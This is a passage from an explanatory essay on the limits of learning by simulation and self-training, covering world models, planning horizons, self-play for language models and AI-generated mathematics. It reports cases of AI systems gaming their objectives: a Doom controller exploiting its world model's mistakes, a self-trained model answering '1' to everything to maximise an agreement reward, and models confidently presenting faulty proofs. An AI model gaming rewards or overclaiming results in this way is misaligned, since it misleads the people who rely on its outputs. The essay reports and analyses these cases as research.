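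Of these repairs, the nine rounds of attack and defense come closest to what a closed system could do alone. Each defender soon learned to beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95 percent of games, and the final defender was much harder to beat when it searched more. But the next attacker usually found another version of the ring, with different stones inside it or a different shape. The networks seemed to need fresh examples each time, although these differences hardly affect how difficult the defense is for people, and an experienced player can easily explain it to a novice.

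Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Unlimited simulation would remove that obstacle. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully secure. They also suggest training methods that keep a varied population of opponents, so that a program trains against strategies unlike its own.

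## What happens when the simulated world differs from the real one?

A simulated game of Go follows the same rules as a real one. Outside games, nobody can give a machine the exact rules, so it has to learn a world model from observations, and the model will contain mistakes. Even small mistakes can add up, because each simulated step starts from the result of the previous one.

Suppose a world model predicts each step correctly 99 percent of the time, and a single wrong step puts the rest of the simulation off course. The chance that the simulation is still correct after *n* steps is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90 percent after 10 steps, 37 percent after 100, and less than 1 percent after 500. In a video game that updates 20 times per second, 500 steps take 25 seconds.

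Running the same scenario many times and averaging the results may not help much, because a learned model tends to repeat its mistakes, as with the firefighter who had only seen new harnesses. Making the model more accurate helps much more. If the model made a mistake in only 0.1 percent of steps, a simulation would have a 61 percent chance of running 500 steps without one.

This arithmetic is too pessimistic for some problems, because many errors shrink as the simulation runs. If we simulate a ball rolling into a bowl and start it slightly too far to the left, it still ends up at the bottom. In other problems, small errors grow, and the forecast fails sooner than the percentages suggest.

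### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma*, which goes back to Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), limits the error in a model's estimate of a plan's value. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a version for plans with a fixed number of steps, *H*. The agent earns between 0 and 1 point at each step, and the plan's value is the total the agent can expect to earn.

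The model can be wrong in two ways. Its prediction of the points earned at a step may be off by up to *r*. It may also misplace up to a share *e* of the probability of what happens next. For example, if the real chance of rain is 30 percent and the model's figure is 31 percent, *e* is 0.01. The lemma states that

|real value − simulated value| ≤ *rH* + *eH*(*H* − 1)/2

The formula adds up the most error that each step can contribute. At a step with *k* more steps to come, the error in predicted points adds at most *r*. The misplaced probability can lead to the wrong situation, but the remaining *k* steps can earn only between 0 and *k* points, so this adds at most *ek*. Each step therefore contributes at most *r* + *ek*, where *k* ranges from 0 at the last step to *H* − 1 at the first. The numbers from 0 to *H* − 1 sum to *H*(*H* − 1)/2, which gives the formula.

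Errors in predicting what happens next are the more serious kind in long plans, because the harm they can do grows with the square of the plan's length. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this as the reason some methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time.

Lobel and Parr point out that the formula overcounts. If a model misplaces 1 percent of the probability at every step, the formula eventually counts more than 100 percent as misplaced. They instead keep track of how much of the probability is still in the right place, which is at least (1 − *e*)ᵗ after *t* steps. This is the same calculation as 0.99ⁿ, and it gives a lower limit on the error:

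*H* − (1 − *r*)(1 − (1 − *e*)ᴴ)/*e*

The table shows both limits for a model that predicts points perfectly but misplaces 1 percent of the probability at each step. The errors are percentages of the maximum points the plan could earn.

| Steps in the plan | Largest error, original lemma | Largest error, Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 50% | 37% |
| 500 | 250% | 80% |

Lobel and Parr also describe a case that reaches their limit, which proves that the limit is the best possible. In the example's real world, the agent earns a point at every step. In the model, it has a small chance at each step of falling into a state where it earns nothing and cannot leave. Since better mathematics cannot improve the limit, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) suggests that progress has to come from how researchers train their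 simulators. But this example is the worst case, and few real mistakes are so permanent.

The lemma applies to a plan chosen in advance. An agent that uses the model to choose its plan can lose up to twice as much, because it may overrate the plan it chooses and underrate the one it should have chosen.

Another version of the lemma in the 2022 survey poses a bigger problem for the simulation argument. It divides the error into the model's inaccuracy on its training data and the difference between the new policy and the one that produced the data. A system that learned its world model from records of human behavior would have to act differently from people to outperform them. The more its behavior differed from theirs, the weaker the guarantee that its simulations were accurate.

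### Why looking less far ahead can help

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that with a poor model, a shorter planning horizon can produce better results in the real world. Even a system with unlimited simulation, then, should not always look as far ahead as possible.

A number *γ*, called the discount factor, controlled how far ahead the program looked. A reward *t* steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, so the program effectively looks about 1/(1 − *γ*) steps ahead, or about 100 steps when *γ* is 0.99.

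The researchers generated 1,000 small artificial worlds, each with ten possible situations and two possible actions. For each world, the program estimated a model from between 5 and 50 short runs of random actions. It then found the best plan according to that model, using different values of *γ*. The researchers measured how well each plan did in the true world, where *γ* was always 0.99.

As *γ* increased, the real results first improved and then got worse. On average, the best value was between about 0.4 and 0.65, which means looking only two or three steps ahead. The best value rose as the program got more data.

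These worlds were so small that the program could find the exact best plan in its model. Unlimited simulation could not have improved on that plan, yet the program got better real results when it ignored most of the future.

Jiang and colleagues explain this as *overfitting*, which means learning accidental features of the data. If *γ* is 0, only the immediate reward matters, so the best plan does not depend on predictions at all. As *γ* rises, more and more plans could turn out best, depending on what the model predicts, and errors in the model have more chances to pick the wrong one. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the program knows them, the loss compared with the best possible plan is, with high probability, at most

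(0.99 − *γ*)/(0.01(1 − *γ*)) + (2/(1 − *γ*)²)√(*C*/2*n*)

Here *n* is the number of times the program has observed each action in each situation, and *C* grows with the number of plans that could turn out best. The part before the plus sign is the loss from ignoring the distant future, and it falls to zero as *γ* approaches 0.99. The part after it is the loss from planning with an imperfect model. This loss grows with *γ* and shrinks with *n*, which simulated observations do not increase.

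The researchers also tested the opposite case, in which the program had an accurate model but could run only a limited number of simulations. In RockSample, a standard planning problem, looking a moderate distance ahead again worked best. The best distance increased as they raised the number of simulations from 5,000 to 20,000 and then to 100,000. Unlimited simulation would therefore justify looking much further ahead if the model was accurate, but would not help if the model was poor because of a lack of data.

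*HaM-World* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a modern neural network. Its planner normally looks 6 steps ahead, then gets a real observation before planning again. Across four control tasks, the best planning distance was between 6 and 14 steps. When the planner looked 20 steps ahead, results on three of the four tasks were 9 to 86 percent worse than with 6 steps.

A closed system could at least find out how far to look ahead, which is set by the discount factor *γ*. Jiang and colleagues divided the data into three parts, made plans using different values of *γ* with a model based on two of them, and tested the plans on a model based on the third. After repeating this with each third held out, they picked the value of *γ* that did best. The results were close to those of the best fixed value for each amount of data.

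How far ahead a system can usefully simulate can also vary between situations. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a program that estimates how quickly its model's errors build up around each situation and simulates fewer steps ahead where they build up fast. It learned more efficiently than programs that didn't do this. So a poor model limits how long the system's plans can be, but it doesn't have to make extra simulation harmful.

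### Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

A planner keeps whichever plan has the best simulated result. A mistake that makes a bad plan look worse therefore has no effect, but one that makes a plan look better than it is has a good chance of affecting the choice. Researchers call this problem *model exploitation*, or sometimes model bias (*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, 2026).

Suppose one plan in a thousand looks perfect only because of a mistake in the model, and would fail in reality. A planner that compares ten plans has a 1 percent chance of finding one of these. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63 percent, and with 10,000 it is almost certain. The planner would then choose the bad plan over many that would have worked, so in this case more simulation makes its real results worse.

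*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives an early example, using a part of the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute.

The researchers recorded 10,000 games in which a program moved at random. They used the recordings to train a world model that predicted what the player would see next and whether the player would die. Then they trained a small controller to survive as long as possible inside the model, without playing the real game.

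In early experiments, the controller found a way to move that stopped the monsters from shooting in some simulated games. Sometimes it moved in a way that made fireballs disappear as they began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also had access to the world model's internal state, which the researchers compare to seeing a game engine's memory.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case and observes that an agent trained in a world model optimizes against the quirks of a neural network.

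Ha and Schmidhuber added randomness to the model's predictions to make the model harder to exploit. They adjusted the amount with a temperature setting and tested the controller trained at each temperature in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
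| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random moves scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect simulated scores did slightly worse than chance. At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so it had nothing to learn. This probably explains its low real score, rather than the controller having found a trick for beating the simulation.

At a temperature of 1.15, the controller scored 1,092, compared with 820 for the best program on a public leaderboard. The world model couldn't track the number of monsters, so a simulation can be useful without being very accurate.

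But the researchers found the best temperature by testing the controllers in the real game. Going by the simulated scores alone, they would have chosen the lowest temperature, which had the worst real result. *Physical AI* (2026) says more generally that evaluating what an agent has learned in imagination requires either real interaction or data held back from training. A closed system can hold back some of its data, but those data cover only situations that somebody has recorded.

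### Learning Minecraft from recordings

Learned world models have become much better since 2018. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to look for diamonds in the video game Minecraft without letting it play the game.

Minecraft players gather materials and make tools in a large, randomly generated world. To get a diamond, a player must make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, then a stone pickaxe to mine iron, then an iron pickaxe to mine the diamond. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

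Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of play that contractors had recorded, including their actions. It was a closed system during training, which had three stages:

1. A neural network learned to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The researchers extended the network so that it also imitated the players' actions and predicted when they would complete a task, such as mining iron.
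3. The policy practiced inside the world model, starting from recorded moments. Training favored actions that led to better simulated results than expected.

The agent simulated stretches shorter than a whole 20-minute game, so errors had less time to build up. It used a learned estimate of the rewards that would come later. To guard against optimistic predictions, the researchers trained the world model's predictions on an ordinary sample of the recordings and gave only the policy extra practice at imitating successful play.

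They then tested the agent in 1,000 real games of up to an hour each, giving it tasks one at a time from a fixed list. The table compares it with two agents that only imitated the players. One learned from scratch, and the other started with the network that had learned to predict the game.

| Item obtained | Imitation from scratch | Imitation with the world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
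| Iron ingot | 4.3% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

Practice in imagination made little difference to the easy items but raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9 to 29 percent. It also cut the average time to make one from 17 minutes to 13. According to Hafner and colleagues, no earlier agent had obtained diamonds after learning only from recordings. This supports the simulation argument, because the agent did better than imitation could with the same recordings and no new observations.

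Learning to predict the game helped even more than practicing in it, at least for iron pickaxes, where it raised the success rate from 0.6 to 16.9 percent. Some of that gain may have come from seeing more of the recordings, since the agent that imitated from scratch trained only on the parts relevant to the tasks.

Dreamer 4 was still far from superhuman. It got diamonds in about seven games out of a thousand, while experienced players take 20 minutes on average to find one. To test the world model, the researchers had a person play inside it, and the person completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But the model's memory went back only 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

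In the third stage, the researchers penalized the policy for moving too far from its imitation of the players, to keep its behavior reasonable. The penalty probably keeps the policy from exploiting mistakes in the model, but it also makes it harder for the policy to discover a very different way of playing.

Another experiment tested how well a world model can predict a place it has little information about. Minecraft has two other regions, the Nether and the End, which look very different from the ordinary world. The researchers trained a model on video of all three but included the players' actions only for the ordinary world. In the other two regions, the model achieved 76 to 80 percent of the improvement in accuracy that came from training with actions for all three. A model trained without any video of the Nether made poor predictions there. So the network could apply what it had learned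 about actions to another region, but it needed video of that region.

An earlier agent in the same series, Dreamer 3, could play the game while it learned. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every copy the researchers trained in Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps, without human recordings. Hafner and colleagues put its experience at about 1,400 hours of play, little more than half of what Dreamer 4 was trained on. The comparison is loose, because Dreamer 3 had simpler controls for making tools, received its inventory as data, and was counted as finding diamonds if it did so at any point. Still, it suggests that being able to try things in the game helps a lot.

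Many current systems use new real-world data to correct their models. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which trains robot policies inside a world model that predicts video and whether the robot will succeed. As the policy improves, its new attempts are used to update the model, because a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that only the changed policy reaches. These attempts have to take place outside the model, since attempts inside it would repeat its mistakes. *Physical AI* describes a similar approach in DayDreamer, which keeps collecting new experience from physical robots. *Physical AI* also says that learning from recordings is still limited by the data that already exist.

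### When errors grow exponentially

In some systems, even perfect knowledge of the rules isn't enough to predict far ahead. In *chaotic* systems, such as the weather, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Forecasters can observe the atmosphere in only a limited number of places, so their picture of it contains small errors, which grow until the forecast is useless.

Suppose a measurement has an error of *d*, errors double every *T* days, and a forecast stops being useful when its error reaches *D*. The forecast then lasts for

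*T* log₂(*D*/*d*)

days. If the measurement becomes ten times more accurate, this adds *T* log₂ 10, or about 3.3 doubling times, however accurate the measurement already was.

For example, if errors double every day and a forecast remains useful until its error has grown a thousandfold, it lasts about 10 days. With a starting measurement ten times more accurate, the forecast takes about 13 days to reach the same error, and with one a hundred times more accurate, nearly 17. A 30-day forecast would require a measurement a million times more accurate than the first. Improving accuracy helped more in the earlier calculation, where a model that made a tenth as many mistakes per step could predict about ten times further ahead.

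A closed system could use unlimited computing to estimate the starting state somewhat better, by finding the state that best explains all its past measurements. But it never gets another measurement, so its most recent data gets older every day. A human weather forecaster whose forecast for next week is wrong can make a new one tomorrow with new data.

The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that there is a fundamental limit on how intelligent anything can be, because intelligent decisions depend on predictions and predictions are limited. In a passage that Sotala quotes, Lawrence says that simulating the world exactly becomes exponentially more complex as we look further ahead. We therefore have to simplify, and the errors from simplifying accumulate. At some point the future becomes "too misty to compute any more", and more computing power doesn't help.

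A system with unlimited computing wouldn't need to simplify its simulations to save computation, which answers part of this argument, but it would still lack the measurements.

Sotala accepts that prediction has limits, but argues that this doesn't mean people are close to them, or that an AI would take long to get from below human ability to above it. The superforecasters' results suggest that most people are not close to those limits.

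People may be closer to the limit in long-term political forecasting. Sotala quotes Kahneman and Klein (2009), who discuss Tetlock's earlier finding that experts were no better at it than newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible because large historical developments are too complex. The experts' failure is weak evidence for this, since the long plateau in human Go also looked like a limit until programs passed it.

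Kahneman and Klein's thought experiment is more convincing. They ask us to suppose that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had each been conceived as a girl. Twentieth-century history would have gone differently, and nobody thinking about politics in 1870 could have predicted the sex of three children not yet conceived.

People can often make good decisions without a precise forecast. Kahneman and Klein note that poker and warfare are very uncertain, but the best moves still reliably improve the chances of success. A poker player can know that a bet is good without knowing the next card, and an engineer can design a bridge to survive any likely storm without predicting when storms will come.

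For this kind of decision, unlimited simulation could let a system test each plan against millions of possible futures, choose one that does well in nearly all of them, and prepare a response for each way it might go wrong. This would work only if the simulated futures included something close to what actually happens. If the engineer's model left out the way wind can make a bridge twist, she could simulate every storm in history and still approve a bridge that wind would destroy.

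## Can language models improve by thinking and practising on their own?

The world models in the Doom and Minecraft experiments simulated what a player would see, whereas a language model simulates in words. It can work through a problem, drop an approach that fails, or write out how an argument would go. Most of its knowledge comes from *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of human writing.

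A language model can use extra computing to think longer about a question without changing its weights. It can also set itself problems, attempt them and train on the results. This training changes its weights, so it affects the model's answers to all later questions.

### A hundred tries at one question

The simplest way to think longer is to try again. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance that *k* tries include at least one right answer is

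1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

*Pass@k* is the chance that a model gets at least one right answer in *k* tries. If each try independently has a 1 percent chance of being right, *pass@k* is 63 percent for 100 tries and 95 percent for 300.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues measured how much repeated tries help. One model fixed 15.9 percent of a set of real software bugs on its first try. With 250 tries per bug, it produced a working fix for 56 percent, while the best system at the time fixed 43 percent with a single try. Models have improved enormously since, but repeated tries help a better model on harder problems in the same way.

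The extra tries help only if there is a way to pick out a right one. Test programs did this for the bugs. Brown and colleagues also used mathematics problems without an automatic check, and chose an answer either by majority vote among the tries or with a second model that scored them. Both methods stopped improving after a few hundred tries, although the share of problems with at least one right answer among them kept growing.

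Voting stops helping because, with enough tries, the winner is almost always the answer the model was already most likely to give. If a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, the right answer will sometimes win a vote over a handful of tries, but almost never over 10,000. The driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel ran into the same limit.

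A scoring program has a different weakness, which is that it can accept wrong answers. Suppose 1 percent of attempts are right, and the scorer accepts all of those and 1 percent of the wrong ones. About half of the accepted answers are then wrong, and making more attempts doesn't change that proportion. For 99 percent of accepted answers to be right, the scorer could accept only about one in every 10,000 wrong answers. The scorer has to be more accurate on harder problems, because a smaller share of the attempts are right.

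This gap between generating and checking can be large in research mathematics. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, leading models confidently produced proofs of all ten in the mathematicians' own trials, but only two held up when experts read them. OpenAI then spent a week on the problems with a newer model. After hearing from experts, the company thought six of the model's proofs were probably right, but mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of them. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

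Thinking for longer can still help a great deal without an outside check. In July 2025, an OpenAI model worked for hours on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, without internet access, code or other tools. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that three former medallists graded the proofs, though OpenAI ran the test itself. The model must have rejected many bad ideas, so its own judgment was good enough for problems of that difficulty.

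### Thinking before the question arrives

A model often has material long before anyone asks about it. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could use that time to prepare. They split mathematics problems into background and a question. The model first read only the background, guessed what somebody might ask, and rewrote the background to include conclusions that seemed useful. It then received the question and answered it from these notes.

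Having a model write notes on background material before a question arrives is a small version of the simulation argument. The model receives no new facts while it prepares the notes, and its weights don't change. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, models with notes needed only about a fifth as much text after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy. More advance thinking raised accuracy by up to 13 percent on school-level word problems and 18 percent on competition problems. When ten questions shared the same background, the average cost of an answer fell by a factor of 2.5, assuming each word written while the user waits costs ten times as much as one written beforehand.

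Most of this is a gain in speed. On the word problems, a model that could think at length after seeing the question did slightly better without the notes, perhaps because they contained distracting material. When the model wrote several independent sets of notes and read them all, five sets generally worked better than ten.

Advance thinking helped most when the question was easy to predict from the background. Notes made before an unpredictable question are likely to be about something else. A closed system that thought for a thousand years before anyone asked it anything would have the same difficulty, though with unlimited computing it could prepare for many more questions.

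### Problems a model sets for itself

The loop of search and training made programs superhuman at board games, where the rules supply the positions and results. For a language model, people normally have to write the problems and answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model invent its own.

All the problems concern short computer programs. Take a program that doubles every number in a list, with the input 1, 2, 3 and the output 2, 4, 6. The model can practise by predicting the output, by finding an input that would give that output, or by writing the program from examples of both. Each round goes like this:

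1. The model proposes a program and an input that differ from its earlier ones.
2. A Python interpreter, which runs code, computes the output. It discards programs that crash or that give different results when run twice.
3. The same model tries to solve the resulting problems, and the interpreter checks its answers.
4. The model trains on rewards for both solving problems and proposing good ones.

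The proposer would produce impossible problems if it were rewarded whenever the solver failed, and trivial ones if it were rewarded whenever the solver succeeded. Zhao and colleagues therefore set its reward at 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, but gave it nothing when *s* was 0 or 1. This favours the hardest problems that the model can still sometimes solve. A problem solved in one of eight attempts, for example, earns 0.875.

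The researchers tested the trained model on coding and mathematics problems written by people. The table compares it with its starting point and with models that other groups had trained on human-written problems. All began as variants of the same model, which has about seven billion weights.

| Model | Human-written problems used | Coding score | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 56.6 | 23.9 |
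| Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 |

Absolute Zero had the best average score across coding and mathematics. Its mathematics score rose by 15 points even though it practised only on code, which suggests that it learned something about careful reasoning and not just about Python. Still, the models that had practised on human-written mathematics problems did better at mathematics.

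Larger models gained more from the same training. The overall score rose by 5.7 points for a model with three billion weights, 10.2 for one with seven billion and 13.2 for one with fourteen billion. The smallest model seemed to level off on the kinds of problem they practised, while the others were still improving. That fits Schaul's condition that a learner needs enough capacity as well as enough experience.

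"Zero" refers only to the practice problems. The model had already learned from human text and code, and it relied on the interpreter throughout. It also started with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, although Zhao and colleagues say it did not need it. The system was still closed during training, since an interpreter needs no outside information. So self-made practice can improve a language model, but these models were small, and even the improved ones failed about half of the test problems.

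R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, works without the interpreter. It starts with two copies of one model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them. The solver tries each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. The challenger gets the highest reward for questions on which about half of the solver's answers match the most common one. One small model gained 6.5 points on mathematics tests and 7.5 on tests of general reasoning. R-Zero needs less outside help than Absolute Zero, but nothing guarantees that the answers it counts as correct are right.

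Several papers have extended the approach. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies it to models that interpret images. One role proposes a picture and a question, another writes code that draws the picture, and a third answers the question. *LongZero* (2026) applies training without human data to reasoning about long texts. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge alongside the challenger and the solver.

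*Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that use a search tool. It reports that earlier methods that also relied on self-made data often do poorly on open-domain questions, partly because the data lack variety and the models can't search. With search, the agents matched or beat strong systems trained on human-written questions, but they were drawing on outside information and so not improving by thought alone.

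### When a model marks its own work

A language model can improve by training on its own judgments because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Most people can tell whether a completed sudoku is right, including many they could not have solved. If a model recognizes good answers more reliably than it produces them, it can use its judgments to improve its answers. At some point, though, it will produce good answers about as reliably as it recognizes them, and further training on its judgments will then help little.

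In R-Zero, the solver's majority answers also became less accurate. Huang and colleagues checked them against a stronger model's answers and found that 79 percent were right in the first round but only 63 percent in the third. The challenger had learned to write harder questions, which the majority gets wrong more often. The solver's scores still rose over those rounds.

Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues used a similar method for longer in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). Their model practised on mathematics problems and received a reward whenever an answer matched the majority of its attempts. At first it improved about as fast as a model trained on the true answers. After much more training, its accuracy collapsed, and by then it had begun to give the same answer to nearly every problem.

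This happened because the reward measures how well the model's answers agree with each other, and they agree perfectly when the model answers "1" to everything. Correct answers were merely the easiest way to reach agreement at the beginning. The model also could not have detected the collapse from its own reward, which was highest when the answers were worthless.

Stopping early prevents this, if there is a way to tell when to stop. A closed system could keep a set of old problems with known answers and test itself on them periodically, as Jiang and colleagues did with their held-out data. This would reveal a decline on the kinds of problems people had already solved. But to become superhuman, the system would have to improve on problems beyond those, for which it has no known answers to check against.

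### New abilities or steadier ones

Even when the rewards are correct, it isn't obvious what the training adds. A model that goes from solving a problem once in a hundred tries to solving it every time becomes much more useful, but someone with a good checker could have got the same answer from the old model by running it enough times.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Absolute Zero, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The trained models did much better with one try per problem, but with hundreds of tries, the original models caught up and then solved more problems. The researchers concluded that the training makes a model choose good lines of reasoning more often, but that the model could already produce those lines,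 and that some others become so rare that they are effectively lost.

In a hypothetical case where the curves cross, an untrained model has a 5 percent chance of solving each problem in a set on each try. Training raises that chance to 90 percent for six in ten of the problems and lowers it to zero for the rest.

| Tries per problem | Solved by the untrained model | Solved by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
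| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon and covered too few kinds of problem. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model never solved, however many tries it had. The improvement was largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests, where the starting model was already strong, they saw the same pattern as Yue's team.

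In another reply, Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) questioned how success was measured. The answer to a competition problem is often a small whole number, so a model with a thousand tries may reach it through faulty reasoning. They counted a try as a success only if the answer was correct and another model judged the reasoning sound. By this measure, the trained model kept its lead on recent competition problems even with many tries. But Yue's team had checked some of the reasoning by hand and found that the untrained models solved a number of hard problems properly, so lucky guesses explain only part of the team's result.

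People disagree partly because they mean different things when they say a model lacks an ability. If the chance of a right answer is one in a million, 1,024 tries will find one in only about one experiment in a thousand, so researchers will almost always record a zero. If training then raises the chance to one in two, some people will call that a new ability and others will say an old one has become reliable. Unlimited simulation with a perfect checker would eventually find a right answer whenever the chance is above zero. A real system can make only a limited number of tries, so in practice the improvement from one in a million is as useful as a new ability.

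Training can also build on itself. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model made-up operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for correctly predicting the result of applying two in a row. The model also got much better at chains of three or more, which it had never practised. AlphaGo Zero is the clearest precedent, but it learned from millions of reliably scored games, and ProRL had a reliable check for every kind of problem in its collection.

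### Copies of copies

Training language models on their own output can also make them worse. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on encyclopedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and so on. After nine generations, a passage meant to be about medieval church architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. The researchers call this degradation *model collapse*.

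Part of the cause is sampling. Suppose one sentence in a hundred mentions some unusual fact, and the next model learns from a sample of 100 sentences. There is a 37 percent chance that the sample leaves the fact out. A model trained without the fact will not write about it, so no later generation can recover it. Rare things therefore disappear first, and each generation's writing is less varied than the last. Each model also makes mistakes, which the next one learns as if they were true.

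The decline depends on throwing the old data away. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original text in every round, the model got only slightly worse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) worked out a simple case, in which each generation fits a straight-line relationship to data that the previous one produced. If new data replace the old, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the new data are added to everything that came before, the extra error from the *i*th generation shrinks like 1/*i*², and the total never exceeds

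1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6

or about 1.64 times the error of the first generation. A closed system can do this easily, because it can keep the library it started with.

A model can also discard bad text before training on it. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues (2024) found that even an imperfect verifier could prevent collapse in a mathematical task and in writing news summaries. Absolute Zero trains on its own output round after round, but a code interpreter checks every answer by running the program.

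However, avoiding collapse does not make a model smarter than its sources. *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, a 2023 essay whose title uses slang for a sudden rise in AI ability, suggests that a model trained on human writing could extrapolate somewhat beyond human intelligence, perhaps to an IQ of about 240. To go further, it would have to generate an internet-sized body of text at that level itself. The essay estimates that imitating a mind *k* times as intelligent requires *k* times as much text, and that each piece takes *k* times as much computation to produce, so the total computation grows with *k*². For an IQ of 240 instead of 100, that is almost six times the computation needed to simulate the writing of today's internet.

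The numbers are guesses, and a system with unlimited computing could meet any such requirement. But the essay adds that some of the simulated authors would be scientists reporting experiments, and someone would have to carry out those experiments. A postscript makes an exception for mathematics, physical actions in simulated environments and perhaps programming, where a system can get quick and reliable feedback. It says that far superhuman performance is feasible in those fields, and that superhuman mathematicians might appear long before comparable scientists.

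### Seven hundred manuscripts

Models have since improved very quickly at mathematics. *AI in math*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organization that tests models, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index in September 2026. That month Epoch also introduced FrontierMath Erdős, a test of 68 problems that were all still unsolved in August. These problems have no answer key, so models have to prove or disprove them.

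Researchers increasingly rely on Lean, the proof checker in Schaul's example, to verify proofs. In August, OpenAI published results on ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that all ten came with complete Lean proofs. In September, the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that OpenAI's agents worked for about 88 hours, and that translating the result into Lean and checking it took another 17. The institute that awards the prize has said only that the problem has "apparently" been solved.

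The largest release came on October 6, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each family answers about one problem, the model succeeded on around 9 percent of them. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single agent responding to a single prompt. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* contrasts this with Navier–Stokes, for which the company used a large swarm of agents.

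About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. For the others, readers had to trust the written argument, and problems appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It revised fourteen more. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

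Independent checking has barely begun. An advisory group of mathematicians helped OpenAI plan the release but stressed that its participation did not validate the results. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that seven seemed relevant to him and that only one had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the papers to be correct or fixable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious.

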